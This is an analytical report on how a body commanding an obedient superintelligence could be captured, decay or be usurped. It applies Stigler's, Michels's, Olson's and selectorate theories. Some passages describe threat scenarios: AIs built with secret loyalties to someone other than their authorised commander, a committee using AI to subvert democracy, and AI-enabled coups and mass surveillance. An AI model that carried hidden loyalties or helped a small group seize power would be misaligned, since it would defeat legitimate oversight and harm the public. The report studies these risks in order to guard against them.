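# How institutions that command a superintelligence could be captured or decay over generations

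## The commanding body and what it would mean for it to decay

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at essentially every intellectual task. If people build one that follows orders, the commanding body is the group whose orders it obeys. This could be a company board, a cabinet, an international council, or one head of state with a few advisers. Like any ruling institution, it could go wrong over time in the ways political scientists call capture and decay. An institution is captured when it is turned from its stated purpose to the benefit of insiders or an organised interest. The insiders of a commanding body are its members and anyone with regular access to them or to the superintelligence. An institution decays when it loses, over time, its ability to pursue its purpose, whether or not anyone gains.

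No commanding body exists yet, though a few people have sketched one. The fullest sketch is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company absorbs its rivals, builds a superintelligence that follows orders, and answers to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single programme to build human-level AI, includes board-approved limits on the authority of AI systems and a plan for responding to power grabs from inside the project. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds of such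 systems, but said the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

A simple hypothetical example is a council of nine people, founded by treaty to use a superintelligence for everyone's benefit. The superintelligence carries out any order that at least five members vote for. The founders intend the council to last for centuries, so many people will hold each seat, and nobody who wrote the charter will be alive to object to how later members interpret it.

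### Why assume obedience

We assume that the council's superintelligence reliably does what its authorised commanders order. This is generous, but it isolates the human problem, because the honesty of the nine council members would hardly matter if the AI pursued aims of its own.

This report assumes that an institution can command a superintelligence, but does not predict it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, granted that people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another, and that the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) was still unsolved. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that no one should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it robustly, and that such control still requires technical work. Kokotajlo and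 his colleagues call the alignment assumptions in the orderly ending of their own scenario optimistic.

Not every developer wants full obedience, either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A superintelligence designed this way would be less useful to a corrupt council and perhaps better for everyone else. But the AI would then be judging what counts as legitimate, so the council would no longer be fully in command.

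People also disagree about whether humans should stay in command. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have argued publicly for keeping people in charge, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control. Rodriguez and Cox describe a different proposal, the later plan from Kokotajlo's group, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group counts concentrated power among the dangers that a slowdown would reduce;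 a council of nine with sole command of a superintelligence is close to what the group hopes to avoid.

### Four fates for the council

In one example of capture, five of the body's nine members owe their seats to the same circle of officials by its fortieth year. They order that a new treatment for ageing go first to "persons essential to good government", and they draw up the list. Five votes are enough to make an order, so the superintelligence obeys, and its perfect obedience offers no protection.

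Decay can happen without benefiting anyone. By the council's second century, its members inherit hundreds of standing orders whose reasons nobody remembers, and they renew them every year. When the sea threatens cities that the founders never thought about, the members cannot decide what they want, and the superintelligence keeps carrying out the old instructions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's account of how once-effective institutions turn rigid or fall to particular interests, and adds that people inside an institution find its decay hard to detect. Decay in which accumulated special interests block change is called sclerosis. If each of the council's nine members came to represent a group with something to lose, the council could fail to pass anything even if its members were capable.

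Usurpation needs an intermediary, a person or group between a ruler and whatever carries out the ruler's orders. Suppose a secretary turns the council's votes into the exact wording that the superintelligence receives. After twenty years, the secretary knows which clauses the members never check. Eventually the secretary's wording alone determines what the superintelligence does, although the nine councillors still meet and vote. Usurpation differs from capture because the councillors are among those who lose by it.

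A council can lose command of its AIs even if each AI obeys its commander. *AI 2027* describes how a chief executive with formal authority over the AIs could order them to build a next generation with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the authorised commander. It suggests that such an order would probably not even be illegal.

The council might also keep to its purpose. After three hundred years, it might have replaced its members many times, rewritten most of its procedures and expelled two people who tried to use the superintelligence for their own advantage, and still be using it for everyone's benefit. Such a council is stable in the sense that it stays faithful to its purpose, even if almost everything else about it changes.

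A council can last a long time and still be captured. That combination is probably the most dangerous, because members who profit from their seats have strong reasons to defend them and would have a superintelligence to do it with. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee eventually has to choose between giving up its monopoly on hard power, first to Congress and perhaps then to the public, and using the AI to subvert democracy and keep its position indefinitely. Giving up power would end the committee's rule, but most people would consider it the better outcome, so the committee's survival is the wrong basis for ranking the two.

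Rost retells, for another purpose, the story of Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military emergency within sixteen days and resigned. His regime was very brief, but it did what it was meant to do. The opposite extreme is lock-in, a state in which some important feature of society becomes very unlikely ever to change. Forethought argues that AI could make institutions close to permanent, and notes that this could preserve liberal democracy or badly chosen values.

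### What an all-capable servant changes

Every ruler so far has depended on other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, which spreads power through society. Anthropic treats this dependence as a natural check, because a power grab has always needed "many hands", and those people can refuse. A superintelligence that obeys nine people weakens this dependence in several ways.

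Labour matters most, because much of the rest follows from it. Forethought estimates that if AI systems match the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, a single company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. A council with such a workforce could keep operating through a general strike.

Weapons that reliably obey the council would also remove a check on its use of force, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would remain, so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

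A human adviser has a career, friends and possibly a conscience, and may resign or talk to a journalist. If it is obedient, the superhuman strategist that Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" has no competing interests or scruples that might lead it to do the same. Members of a commanding body could also use such advice against each other. The committee in *AI 2027* lets every member read the logs of all dealings with the AI, to stop any of them from getting superhuman help in plotting against the rest.

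Surveillance used to take large staffs of informers and clerks. In Amodei's example, a government records conversations in public places, far too many to sift by hand, and uses AI to transcribe them and infer the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. The same tool could be used to watch the council if someone outside it held the records.

People have passed institutions down by word of mouth and in writing, losing something each time. Forethought argues that AI could preserve detailed statements of values without loss, using digital error correction and copies in many locations, and that an institution could ask a fresh copy of an early AI system what the original values imply in a new case. The tenth generation of councillors could in effect consult the founders, but nobody would make them ask or accept the answer.

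All of this makes the council less dependent on people outside it. Many orders are not carried out as intended because the staff have aims of their own. Replacing the staff rids the council of clerks who steal and generals who mutiny, but also of clerks who leak and generals who refuse orders. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the council deserves obedience, and the answer is unlikely to stay the same over several centuries. The nine members are still human, so they age, quarrel, favour relatives, need successors and depend on one another's votes.

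### Rulers and ruled of comparable ability

Most ways of restraining rulers assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and power, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Theorists rarely stated this assumption and didn't have to defend it, since every ruler and every subject had been human. John Rawls required that political power be justifiable by reasons that citizens could accept, which assumes that they can follow the reasons. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, and his remedy assumes that they can recognise arbitrary interference and contest it. Joseph Raz's account of authority requires subjects who can judge an authority's track record.

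Legislators oversee central banks even though they know less about money than central bankers do. They can read the minutes, question the governor and influence who gets the job next. These checks work separately, so a secretive bank still has to testify. Rost argues that they would fail together against a vastly superior mind, because each needs an overseer who can tell good performance from bad. The agent might even understand its principal far better than the principal understands the agent.

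Rost's argument needs adjusting here because it concerns an AI that holds governing authority itself, while the council's AI holds none. Obedience removes the danger that the council's AI will dodge correction, but it does not enable the nine members to judge what they receive. They may order better public health, get a programme that no human can follow step by step, and approve it because the last one worked.

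The argument applies almost fully to the imbalance between the nine and everyone else. A councillor who is no cleverer than a judge or a journalist can, with sole use of a superintelligence, out-argue the court and bury the journalist's question in plausible detail, and no one outside has a comparable mind to check the work. This imbalance comes from exclusive access, so it is easier to fix than the one that worries Rost. Forethought recommends sharing AI capabilities among several independent parties. A legislature with its own system could follow much more of what the council was doing, but the council might not let it keep that system for a century.

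### Faster capture, slower capture or a different kind

A superintelligence seems almost certain to change how the institution commanding it could be captured, but it is much harder to predict whether capture would come faster or slower. It could come faster because a faction that once had to win over an army and a civil service would need only five votes. It could come slower because a perfect record of the charter and continuous accounting make it harder to steal unnoticed, at least while someone on the council wants to see the accounts. The form would change because, where staff can neither steal nor rebel, factions would compete over the few decisions people still make: who gets a seat, who words the orders, who may talk to the superintelligence and who approves its successor.

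No council has ever commanded a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from related subjects. Political theory explains why officials and organised groups use institutions for their own ends, but its writers mostly had in mind rulers who must pay, persuade or frighten many people. Arguments about AI address the relevant technology but are not empirical evidence, and Forethought's claims about lock-in mostly concern what would be feasible, with little on how likely it is. Statistics on regimes cover many cases, but they tend to record how long a government lasted, which is a poor guide to whom it served.

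Guards, eunuchs and stewards have taken power from their masters, but they had ambitions of their own. We assume the council's AI has none, though its human secretary may. Researchers have tested the obvious remedies, such as rotation, term limits and audits, on ordinary officials, whose work auditors can understand. Experiments on people who hand their work to machines can measure how much skill they lose, though over periods far shorter than a generation.

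The organisations that govern frontier AI today are the closest existing example of a commanding body, but their record covers only years, while the question concerns centuries. Their systems are not superintelligences that obey every order, and courts, competitors and employees still constrain the organisations themselves. Amodei, who runs one of them, nonetheless lists AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to govern them.

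## Theories of capture, oligarchy and sclerosis

Economists and sociologists have tried for more than a century to explain why institutions come to serve people other than those they were founded to serve. The economist George Stigler studied industries and the agencies that regulate them. Robert Michels, a sociologist, asked why socialist parties that preached equality came to be controlled by a few officials. Mancur Olson, another economist, asked why economic growth slows in rich countries after a long peace. All three wrote about rulers who need votes, money, skills or labour from other people, so parts of each theory should fail for the council of nine.

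### How industries acquire their regulators

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizens lack. An industry that can use this power will profit from it. Stigler listed four things industries ask for: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Cash subsidies are often a poor choice, though they are the obvious request, because new firms enter the industry and take a share. Limits on entry keep the benefit among existing firms. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

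Voters put up with this because a few firms gain a lot and each voter loses little. Suppose a rule brings ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million people a little over a dollar each. The firms will hire lobbyists, but nobody will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save a dollar. Elections don't help much, since people vote for representatives who decide hundreds of questions. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries faces ten campaigns to replace him, while the people whose money he saved barely notice. In Stigler's account, the industry gives the political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fund-raising.

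Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits in the early 1930s, and railways had an interest in strict ones because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler predicted looser limits in states where many farmers owned trucks, where the average railway haul was long, and where the roads were good. All three effects were in the predicted direction, and together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But good roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavy trucks, so the test only partly separates his theory from the public-interest theory. A second test,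 on which occupations obtained licensing laws early, gave weaker results. Stigler said they were not robust, and more than half of his coefficients were not statistically significant.

This supports only a tendency, whereas Stigler claimed that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule". An assessment in ProMarket, written fifty years after the article, puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts Stigler's insight but not his absolutism. Peltzman points out that rules can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Established drug companies, for example, can afford safety trials more easily than small innovators can.

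Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter standard for using it. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. By this standard, an industry can gain from a rule without having captured anyone. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still benefits the public, but less than it would without industry pressure.

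The council's order that a treatment for ageing go first to "persons essential to good government" would probably meet this standard. The charter defines the public interest as everyone's benefit, and the list of recipients shows the shift away from it. Evidence of the five members' intent would be in the logs of their dealings with the superintelligence, if anyone outside could read them. If the council had instead sent the treatment to nurses first because a nurses' association made a good case, that would be influence rather than capture, and possibly good policy.

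Stigler's mechanism depends on policymakers who want votes and resources from industry. The council in the example faces no elections, and its superintelligence can produce most of what an industry could offer, so most outside lobbies would lose their leverage. Oil refiners, for example, would have no campaign to fund and could not frighten the council by closing a refinery. A firm that owned the council's computers might keep some leverage and use it to lobby the council, much as AI companies lobby governments now.

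The change that takes leverage from the refiners would also take it from everyone else, including nurses. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites who no longer needed human workers would have an incentive to unwind reforms such as public education, but no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, but the argument applies more strongly to the council than to most elites, because the council commands the most capable AI.

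Councillors could still trade favours for things a superintelligence cannot produce, such as a colleague's vote, a seat for a nephew or the admiration of old friends. Stigler suspected that legislators already received much of their pay outside politics, for instance when companies they had helped hired their law firms. He also proposed that any occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. Council seats would be exceptionally valuable, so his theory predicts that councillors would tightly control who else got one.

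Stigler's advice to reformers applies less well to a council that commands a superintelligence. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated, and Stigler thought that preaching to the commissioners was useless. He argued that critics would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the railways. But a council that depends on nobody has no political support for reformers to change, and it may set its own rewards.

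### Why leaders become hard to replace

Michels thought the problem arose inside the organisation. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members. He belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), which also gives the membership figure. He thought that if a party so committed to equality came under the control of a few, any organisation would.

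Michels begins his argument in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, with the size of organizations. Ten thousand people cannot meet to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates, whom they at first control closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and a written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Many early English trade unions appointed delegates in rotation or by lot.

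Then the work became harder. Delegates had to know the law, argue with employers and speak in public, so the unions stopped leaving their selection to chance. Parties opened schools to train officials. Of the 141 students at the Berlin school in 1910–11, 101 already worked in the labour movement or found a job in it straight after the course, and the rest went back to manual labour. As officials learned more, ordinary members could no longer follow their work, and supervision shrank to summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry.

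Leaders who are hard to replace can use that against their followers. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with party members about the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Leaders also come to control appointments. In parts of the German party they took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, and members seldom noticed. When a youth movement sprang up, the party and the unions gave it a central committee on which their representatives outnumbered the young socialists two to one.

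Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy", mainly for the technical reason that organisations cannot do without skilled leaders. He also recognised other causes, including the leaders' wish to protect their own interests and the gratitude and passivity of their followers.

*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes a clear exception to Michels's law. In the International Typographical Union, which represented North American printers, two organised parties competed for office for decades and regularly voted each other out. Printers earned well, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much. They also spent a lot of their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not control. Lipset and his colleagues thought such conditions were rare, so Michels's law still describes a strong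 tendency. Jacobin also treats it as a tendency rather than a law.

Darcy Leach, in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), argued that much of the dispute came from the lack of a definition of oligarchy. Some researchers counted any hierarchy as one. Leach reserved the word for an entrenched minority that lacks legitimacy and generally gets its way even against the majority's wishes. By this definition, a commune with no officers may be an oligarchy, while a union with powerful elected officers may not be. The council is a ruling minority from its first day, so Leach's definition shifts attention to whether people accept its authority and can remove its members.

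An obedient superintelligence weakens the premise about expertise more than any other. A new councillor would not need to understand epidemics or tax law, because the AI does, and would get the same advice as a member who had served for thirty years. If the English unions gave up rotation and selection by lot because of complexity, the council could bring both back. A member's threat to resign would also lose its power, since the other eight could accept the resignation.

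Control of appointments, however, never depended much on expertise. Nine councillors could take turns nominating one another's successors, just as the German socialists did. Authorisation could also replace skill in making leaders indispensable. If the superintelligence obeys only people the charter authorises, no outsider can learn to do without them, however talented she is. Some skills would still matter, such as wording an order or knowing which old orders conflict with a new one, and the secretary who drafts the orders would have most of them.

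Officers of the printers' union could accept losing office because their old jobs were nearly as good. But the gap between commanding a superintelligence and any other job would be larger than any gap Michels saw, so councillors would have more reason than his party officials to hold on to their positions.

### How stable societies fill with coalitions

Olson's theory explains why the trouble grows with time. Suppose all the farmers who grow a crop would gain from a tariff. Each benefits whether or not he pays towards the campaign, so each prefers to let the others pay. Groups can avoid this problem if they have few members or can find what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish individuals according to whether they contribute. For example, a union may be able to make membership a condition of employment. Olson (2008) observes in *collective action* that well-placed groups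 find such incentives more easily than poor ones, and that doctors and lawyers usually organise before labourers do, while the unemployed have no national organisation anywhere.

Organising also takes luck and leadership. In a chapter of *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), reproduced in Counago and Spaves' *Readings #4 (part 1)* (2008), Olson says the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a famous American union leader, got his start when a large load of strawberries reached a Detroit warehouse on a hot day and he persuaded his fellow workers to strike while the fruit was about to spoil. Such opportunities are rare, and Britain had no lasting modern trade union until 1851, almost a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

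Once an organisation exists, it rarely closes, because its officers depend on it for their living. For example, a body that represented the drivers of horse teams will go on to represent truck drivers. New groups keep forming, so a stable society accumulates them. Olson called them distributional coalitions, meaning groups organised to win a larger share of existing wealth, and compared them to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop. These coalitions also decide slowly and resist new technology, which leads to sclerosis.

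### The arithmetic of narrow and encompassing interests

Algebra shows why these groups do so much damage. Let F be a group's share of society's income. If the group wins one unit through a transfer that reduces total output by L units, it bears F × L of that loss. It still gains if F × L is less than 1, which means L is less than 1/F.

A pharmacists' guild whose members earn 2 percent of national income might obtain a law that brings it $1 million but lowers the country's output by $40 million. Its members bear 2 percent of that loss, or $800,000, so they still gain $200,000. The guild would stop seeking such laws only when the country lost $50 for every dollar the guild gained. A group that bore half of all losses would stop at $2. Olson called such a group "encompassing" and insisted in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* (1986) that the same rule covers both narrow and encompassing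 groups. The rule also applies to public improvements. The guild would pay for one only if the country gained at least $50 for each dollar the guild spent, while the encompassing group would require a gain of only $2.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) argues that a ruler who expects to keep collecting taxes has a reason to let his subjects prosper. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year does better by leaving them a reason to work and protecting them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water. If the bandit takes a third of any increase in income, he will pay for roads and courts up to the point where the last dollar he spends adds three dollars to national income.

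*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proved that a self-interested majority that earns market income redistributes less than a self-interested autocrat, because it loses wages and profits as well as tax revenue when output falls. Suppose a majority earns half of all market income and taxes everyone at one third for its own benefit. It receives the third it collects plus half of the remaining two thirds, for a total of two thirds of national income. It stops raising the tax when society loses $1.50 for each dollar the majority gains.

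McGuire and Olson call a majority super-encompassing when it earns such a large fraction of market income that it takes nothing from other people. If it earns 90 percent, only $10 of every $100 in tax comes from other people. If raising that $100 destroys more than about $11 of output, the majority's 90 percent share of the loss is greater than the $10 it gains.

### Testing the theory

Olson's favourite evidence was the economic growth of countries that had lost a war. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, his summary for *Resources*, he wrote that totalitarian rule and Allied occupation had destroyed the interest groups of Germany and Japan, and that both countries then had economic miracles. He added that Britain, which had gone longest without invasion or upheaval, grew the slowest of the developed democracies. The pattern is striking but hard to interpret, because a country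 rebuilding after wartime destruction will grow fast for a while whatever its lobbies do.

Comparisons among American states avoid some of this difficulty. Olson measured each state's age from its admission to the Union, or from the end of the Civil War for the Confederate states. Older states had higher labor union membership and slower income growth. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 later regressions and national case studies of the theory and found that they generally but not universally supported it.

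That is a respectable record for a theory this broad. But Heckelman acknowledges that only a handful of the studies directly tested whether coalitions accumulate in stable societies. Most examined how stability or interest groups relate to economic growth. The claim that coalitions accumulate matters most for a commanding body that has to last for centuries, and it has the least direct support.

Sweden looked like a counterexample to Olson's theory, since it stayed out of the Second World War, kept its lobbies and still grew well. Olson replied, as Econlib recounts, that Swedish lobbies were "encompassing". He had at least defined that term by share of national income, which researchers can measure, so it was harder to use it to explain away any exception.

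Olson later explained why such arrangements tend to break down. If car workers belong to a union that represents all labour, they get the full benefit of any special wage for car workers, while most of the harm falls on others. Their branch will press for that wage, and candidates for the union's leadership need the support of branches. By the 1980s Sweden's main union federation was backing government bailouts of shipyards, apparently at the request of its shipbuilding members, although the bailouts did not serve Swedish labour as a whole. Olson expected large political parties to hold together better in winner-takes-all elections, because an election defeat hurts every wing of the party.

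### Which kind of interest the council would be

The council would not have an encompassing stake in society, even though its power would cover everything. Its nine salaried members and their families would earn a minute fraction of the world's income, so by Olson's arithmetic they could gain from a private favour even if it cost society millions of times what it brought them. Tying their pay to the median income would not help much, because a salary of that size could hardly outweigh what a majority of five members could take.

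Suppose instead that each seat represents a bloc with a tenth of the world's income. A majority of five members acting for all their blocs together would bear half of any loss, so they would stop taking when the total loss reached twice their gain. If each of the five bargains only for her own bloc and trades her vote for the others' support, each would stop only when the total loss reached ten times her bloc's gain. Swedish experience suggests that the second pattern tends to replace the first, and the council would lack the threat of losing an election, which might otherwise hold it together.

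The council could also take half of everything. It would then resemble the settled bandit, who protects his subjects because their work produces his income, and by the arithmetic it should become a more careful steward than the salaried nine. But if machines do the work, the council would have a large stake in total output and almost none in the people who used to produce it. Olson's encompassing ruler is the most comforting case in this literature because he has a reason to protect his subjects, and an all-capable servant removes that reason.

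Olson pointed out that an autocrat who expects to rule briefly gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield during his tenure. A member with three years left might reason the same way, so short terms have a drawback to weigh against their benefits.

The nearest thing to McGuire and Olson's super-encompassing majority would be a council that a very large part of the population could actually dismiss, and whose members had to live on what ordinary people live on. An obedient superintelligence could serve such a council, but the charter would have to impose these conditions, and five members might have enough votes to rewrite the charter.

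### Cheaper factions and cheaper bargains

The coalitions Olson described took decades to form because organisers had to find one another, agree on terms and catch free riders. A superintelligence could do all of this in an afternoon. This would hardly matter inside the council, where nine people can easily conspire without its help and five make a winning coalition (the supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power). It would matter more among the officials, suppliers and regional governments that want something from the council. If they had good AI systems of their own, they might form as many lobbies in a few years as would otherwise have taken a century.

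Easier organisation could also help the people whom Olson thought nobody would organise. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed lose out because there are too many of them to bargain. An AI system that acted for all of a country's patients could track every order on drug prices with almost no effort from each of them. Olson wrote that his argument was probably wrong if any country ever achieved a symmetrical organisation of all its interests. Widely shared AI is perhaps the first technology that could bring this about. But such systems would do little good if the council restricted them to its friends, or if the patients could state their demands but had nothing that the council needed.

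Blocking coalitions should also become easier to find and to buy out. The pharmacists' law leaves the guild $200,000 better off and everyone else $40.2 million worse off. If the losers paid the guild $500,000 to give up the law, both sides would be far better off. Such deals are rare now because the losers are scattered, nobody knows the exact figures, and the guild cannot be sure the money will arrive. Olson conceded that exceptionally astute politicians might sometimes arrange such agreements among all the coalitions in a society. A council could order its superintelligence to calculate the losses, propose the price and guarantee the payment, perhaps for thousands of privileges at once.

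Regular buyouts would encourage people to form new coalitions just to be paid to disband. The council could announce that it will compensate only privileges that existed before a certain date, but it would have to keep to that rule for centuries. Payment also works only on groups that want money. If the superintelligence has made most other things cheap, it is unclear how much money would persuade members who want to keep their seats or pass them to their children. The AI would also look for blocking coalitions only when the council ordered it to, so a coalition that already held five seats could stop the AI from investigating its members.

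In most of Olson's examples, an outside shock ended the sclerosis. Defeat in war broke up the coalitions, or trade and lawmaking moved to a larger territory where the old guilds had no influence, as when the German states formed a customs union. A council defended by a superintelligence may never lose a war, and if it governs the whole world, there is no larger territory.

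## Models of rulers who need few or no supporters

Stigler, Michels and Olson all assumed that rulers need other people. Selectorate theory expresses that need as a number, so it can be used to work out what happens as the number shrinks towards zero. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* and expanded it a year later in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*.

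### Buying support

The selectorate is everyone with a formal or potential say in who rules, and S is its size. W is the size of the winning coalition. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a small group of powerful officials.

A ruler can reward her supporters in two ways. Public goods, such as national defence or honest courts, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as monopolies, bribes and jobs for relatives, go only to the people she picks. She keeps whatever she does not spend. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a ruler has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, each would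 get only $10, so they would rather have the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs 50 of them, whatever the country's population.

Supporters also have to consider what would happen if they changed sides. A challenger can promise a deserter a large reward when he takes power, but he cannot credibly promise to keep her on afterwards. Once in office, he will choose the supporters he gets on with best, and neither of them yet knows whether she will be one of them. The model puts her chance at W/S, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the number of people eligible. If a ruler needs five supporters and 500 people are eligible, a deserter has a 1 percent chance of keeping her place, so she will probably stay loyal, even for modest pay.

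### What loyalty costs

This simplified example keeps the model's private rewards and leaves out public goods. Let R be the ruler's yearly revenue and d be the value people put on a payment next year as a fraction of the same payment now. If d is 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 today.

The ruler pays each supporter an amount g every year. A supporter who stays loyal has an income worth g/(1 − d) in total. If she deserts, the challenger can give her at most an equal share of the whole revenue, R/W, in his first year. After that he pays his supporters g as well, but she has only a W/S chance of being one of them, so her later income is worth d(W/S)g/(1 − d). She stays if loyalty is worth at least as much as desertion, which requires:

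g ≥ (1 − d)R / (W(1 − dW/S))

The ruler therefore pays the W supporters a total of (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S). The table shows this total when R is 100 and d is 0.9.

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Pay for each | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 | any | none | 0 |

A ruler who needs the support of half the selectorate pays supporters about 18 in total, and one who needs a hundredth of it pays about 10. The total hardly changes as the required share shrinks further. Even a single indispensable supporter costs about 10, because a challenger could offer that person the whole revenue for a year, and the ruler has to match the offer. A ruler who needs nobody pays nothing, because a challenger has nobody to bribe.

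The drop saves the ruler a tenth of her revenue, but its political effect is much larger. A ruler with one indispensable general can lose power if he withdraws his support, so he can set conditions. He might refuse to shell a city, for instance. A technology that cut the number of necessary supporters from a million to five would still leave five people who could set conditions, while an obedient superintelligence with a single commander could leave none. Sole command would therefore also tempt anyone close to it, since insiders have staged coups to gain less power than that.

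The floor of 10 depends on the challenger being able to pay a particular deserter in advance. The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of teaching slides, has a one-period version in which the challenger cannot say beforehand who will be in his coalition. If public goods are too expensive for either side to offer, the ruler's bill in that version is R × W/S, where W/S is the share of the selectorate she needs. The bill falls to 1 when she needs a hundredth of the selectorate, so needing no supporters at all would save her only 1 more. For small groups, the version with the floor seems more realistic, since people who plot against a ruler usually know which guard commander they have to win over.

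A ruler can pay supporters less today if they care a lot about the future, because the ruler's promise of future income is more reliable than the challenger's. If d rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total payment to five supporters out of nine falls from 20 to about 2.2. Councillors who had taken the new treatment for ageing and expected to live for centuries might be very patient.

### How well the theory fits the data

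*The Logic of Political Survival* compared countries and reported that larger coalitions brought faster growth, longer lives and higher literacy. But its measures of coalition size (W) came from common ratings of democracy and correlated closely with them (0.8). Showing that coalition size caused these benefits therefore required separating its effects from those of everything else about democracy.

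Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical method used in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* failed to control for democracy. The method gave the same estimates for coalition size as leaving democracy out of the analysis. When Clarke and Stone put democracy back in, 33 of the 70 results they checked either lost statistical significance or changed sign. For example, governments with larger coalitions spent more in the book's analysis but less in the corrected one. The book also estimated that the largest coalitions added about 13.5 years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone thought was more than four times too high.

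In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method and tested their theory again without it. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It therefore seems likely that rulers who need more supporters provide more for the public, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

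The claim about loyalty has weaker support. Clarke and Stone noted that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so those data cannot show whether supporters are loyal because they are replaceable or whether small coalitions behave differently for other reasons. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the concepts are much use in autocracies that have no meaningful formal rules for replacing a leader. It is hard to say who is in the selectorate in such countries. The council's charter would settle that question, since it lists nine voters and requires five votes. But no country in the data had a ruling group of nine that could rule without help from anyone else.

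### States that live on oil

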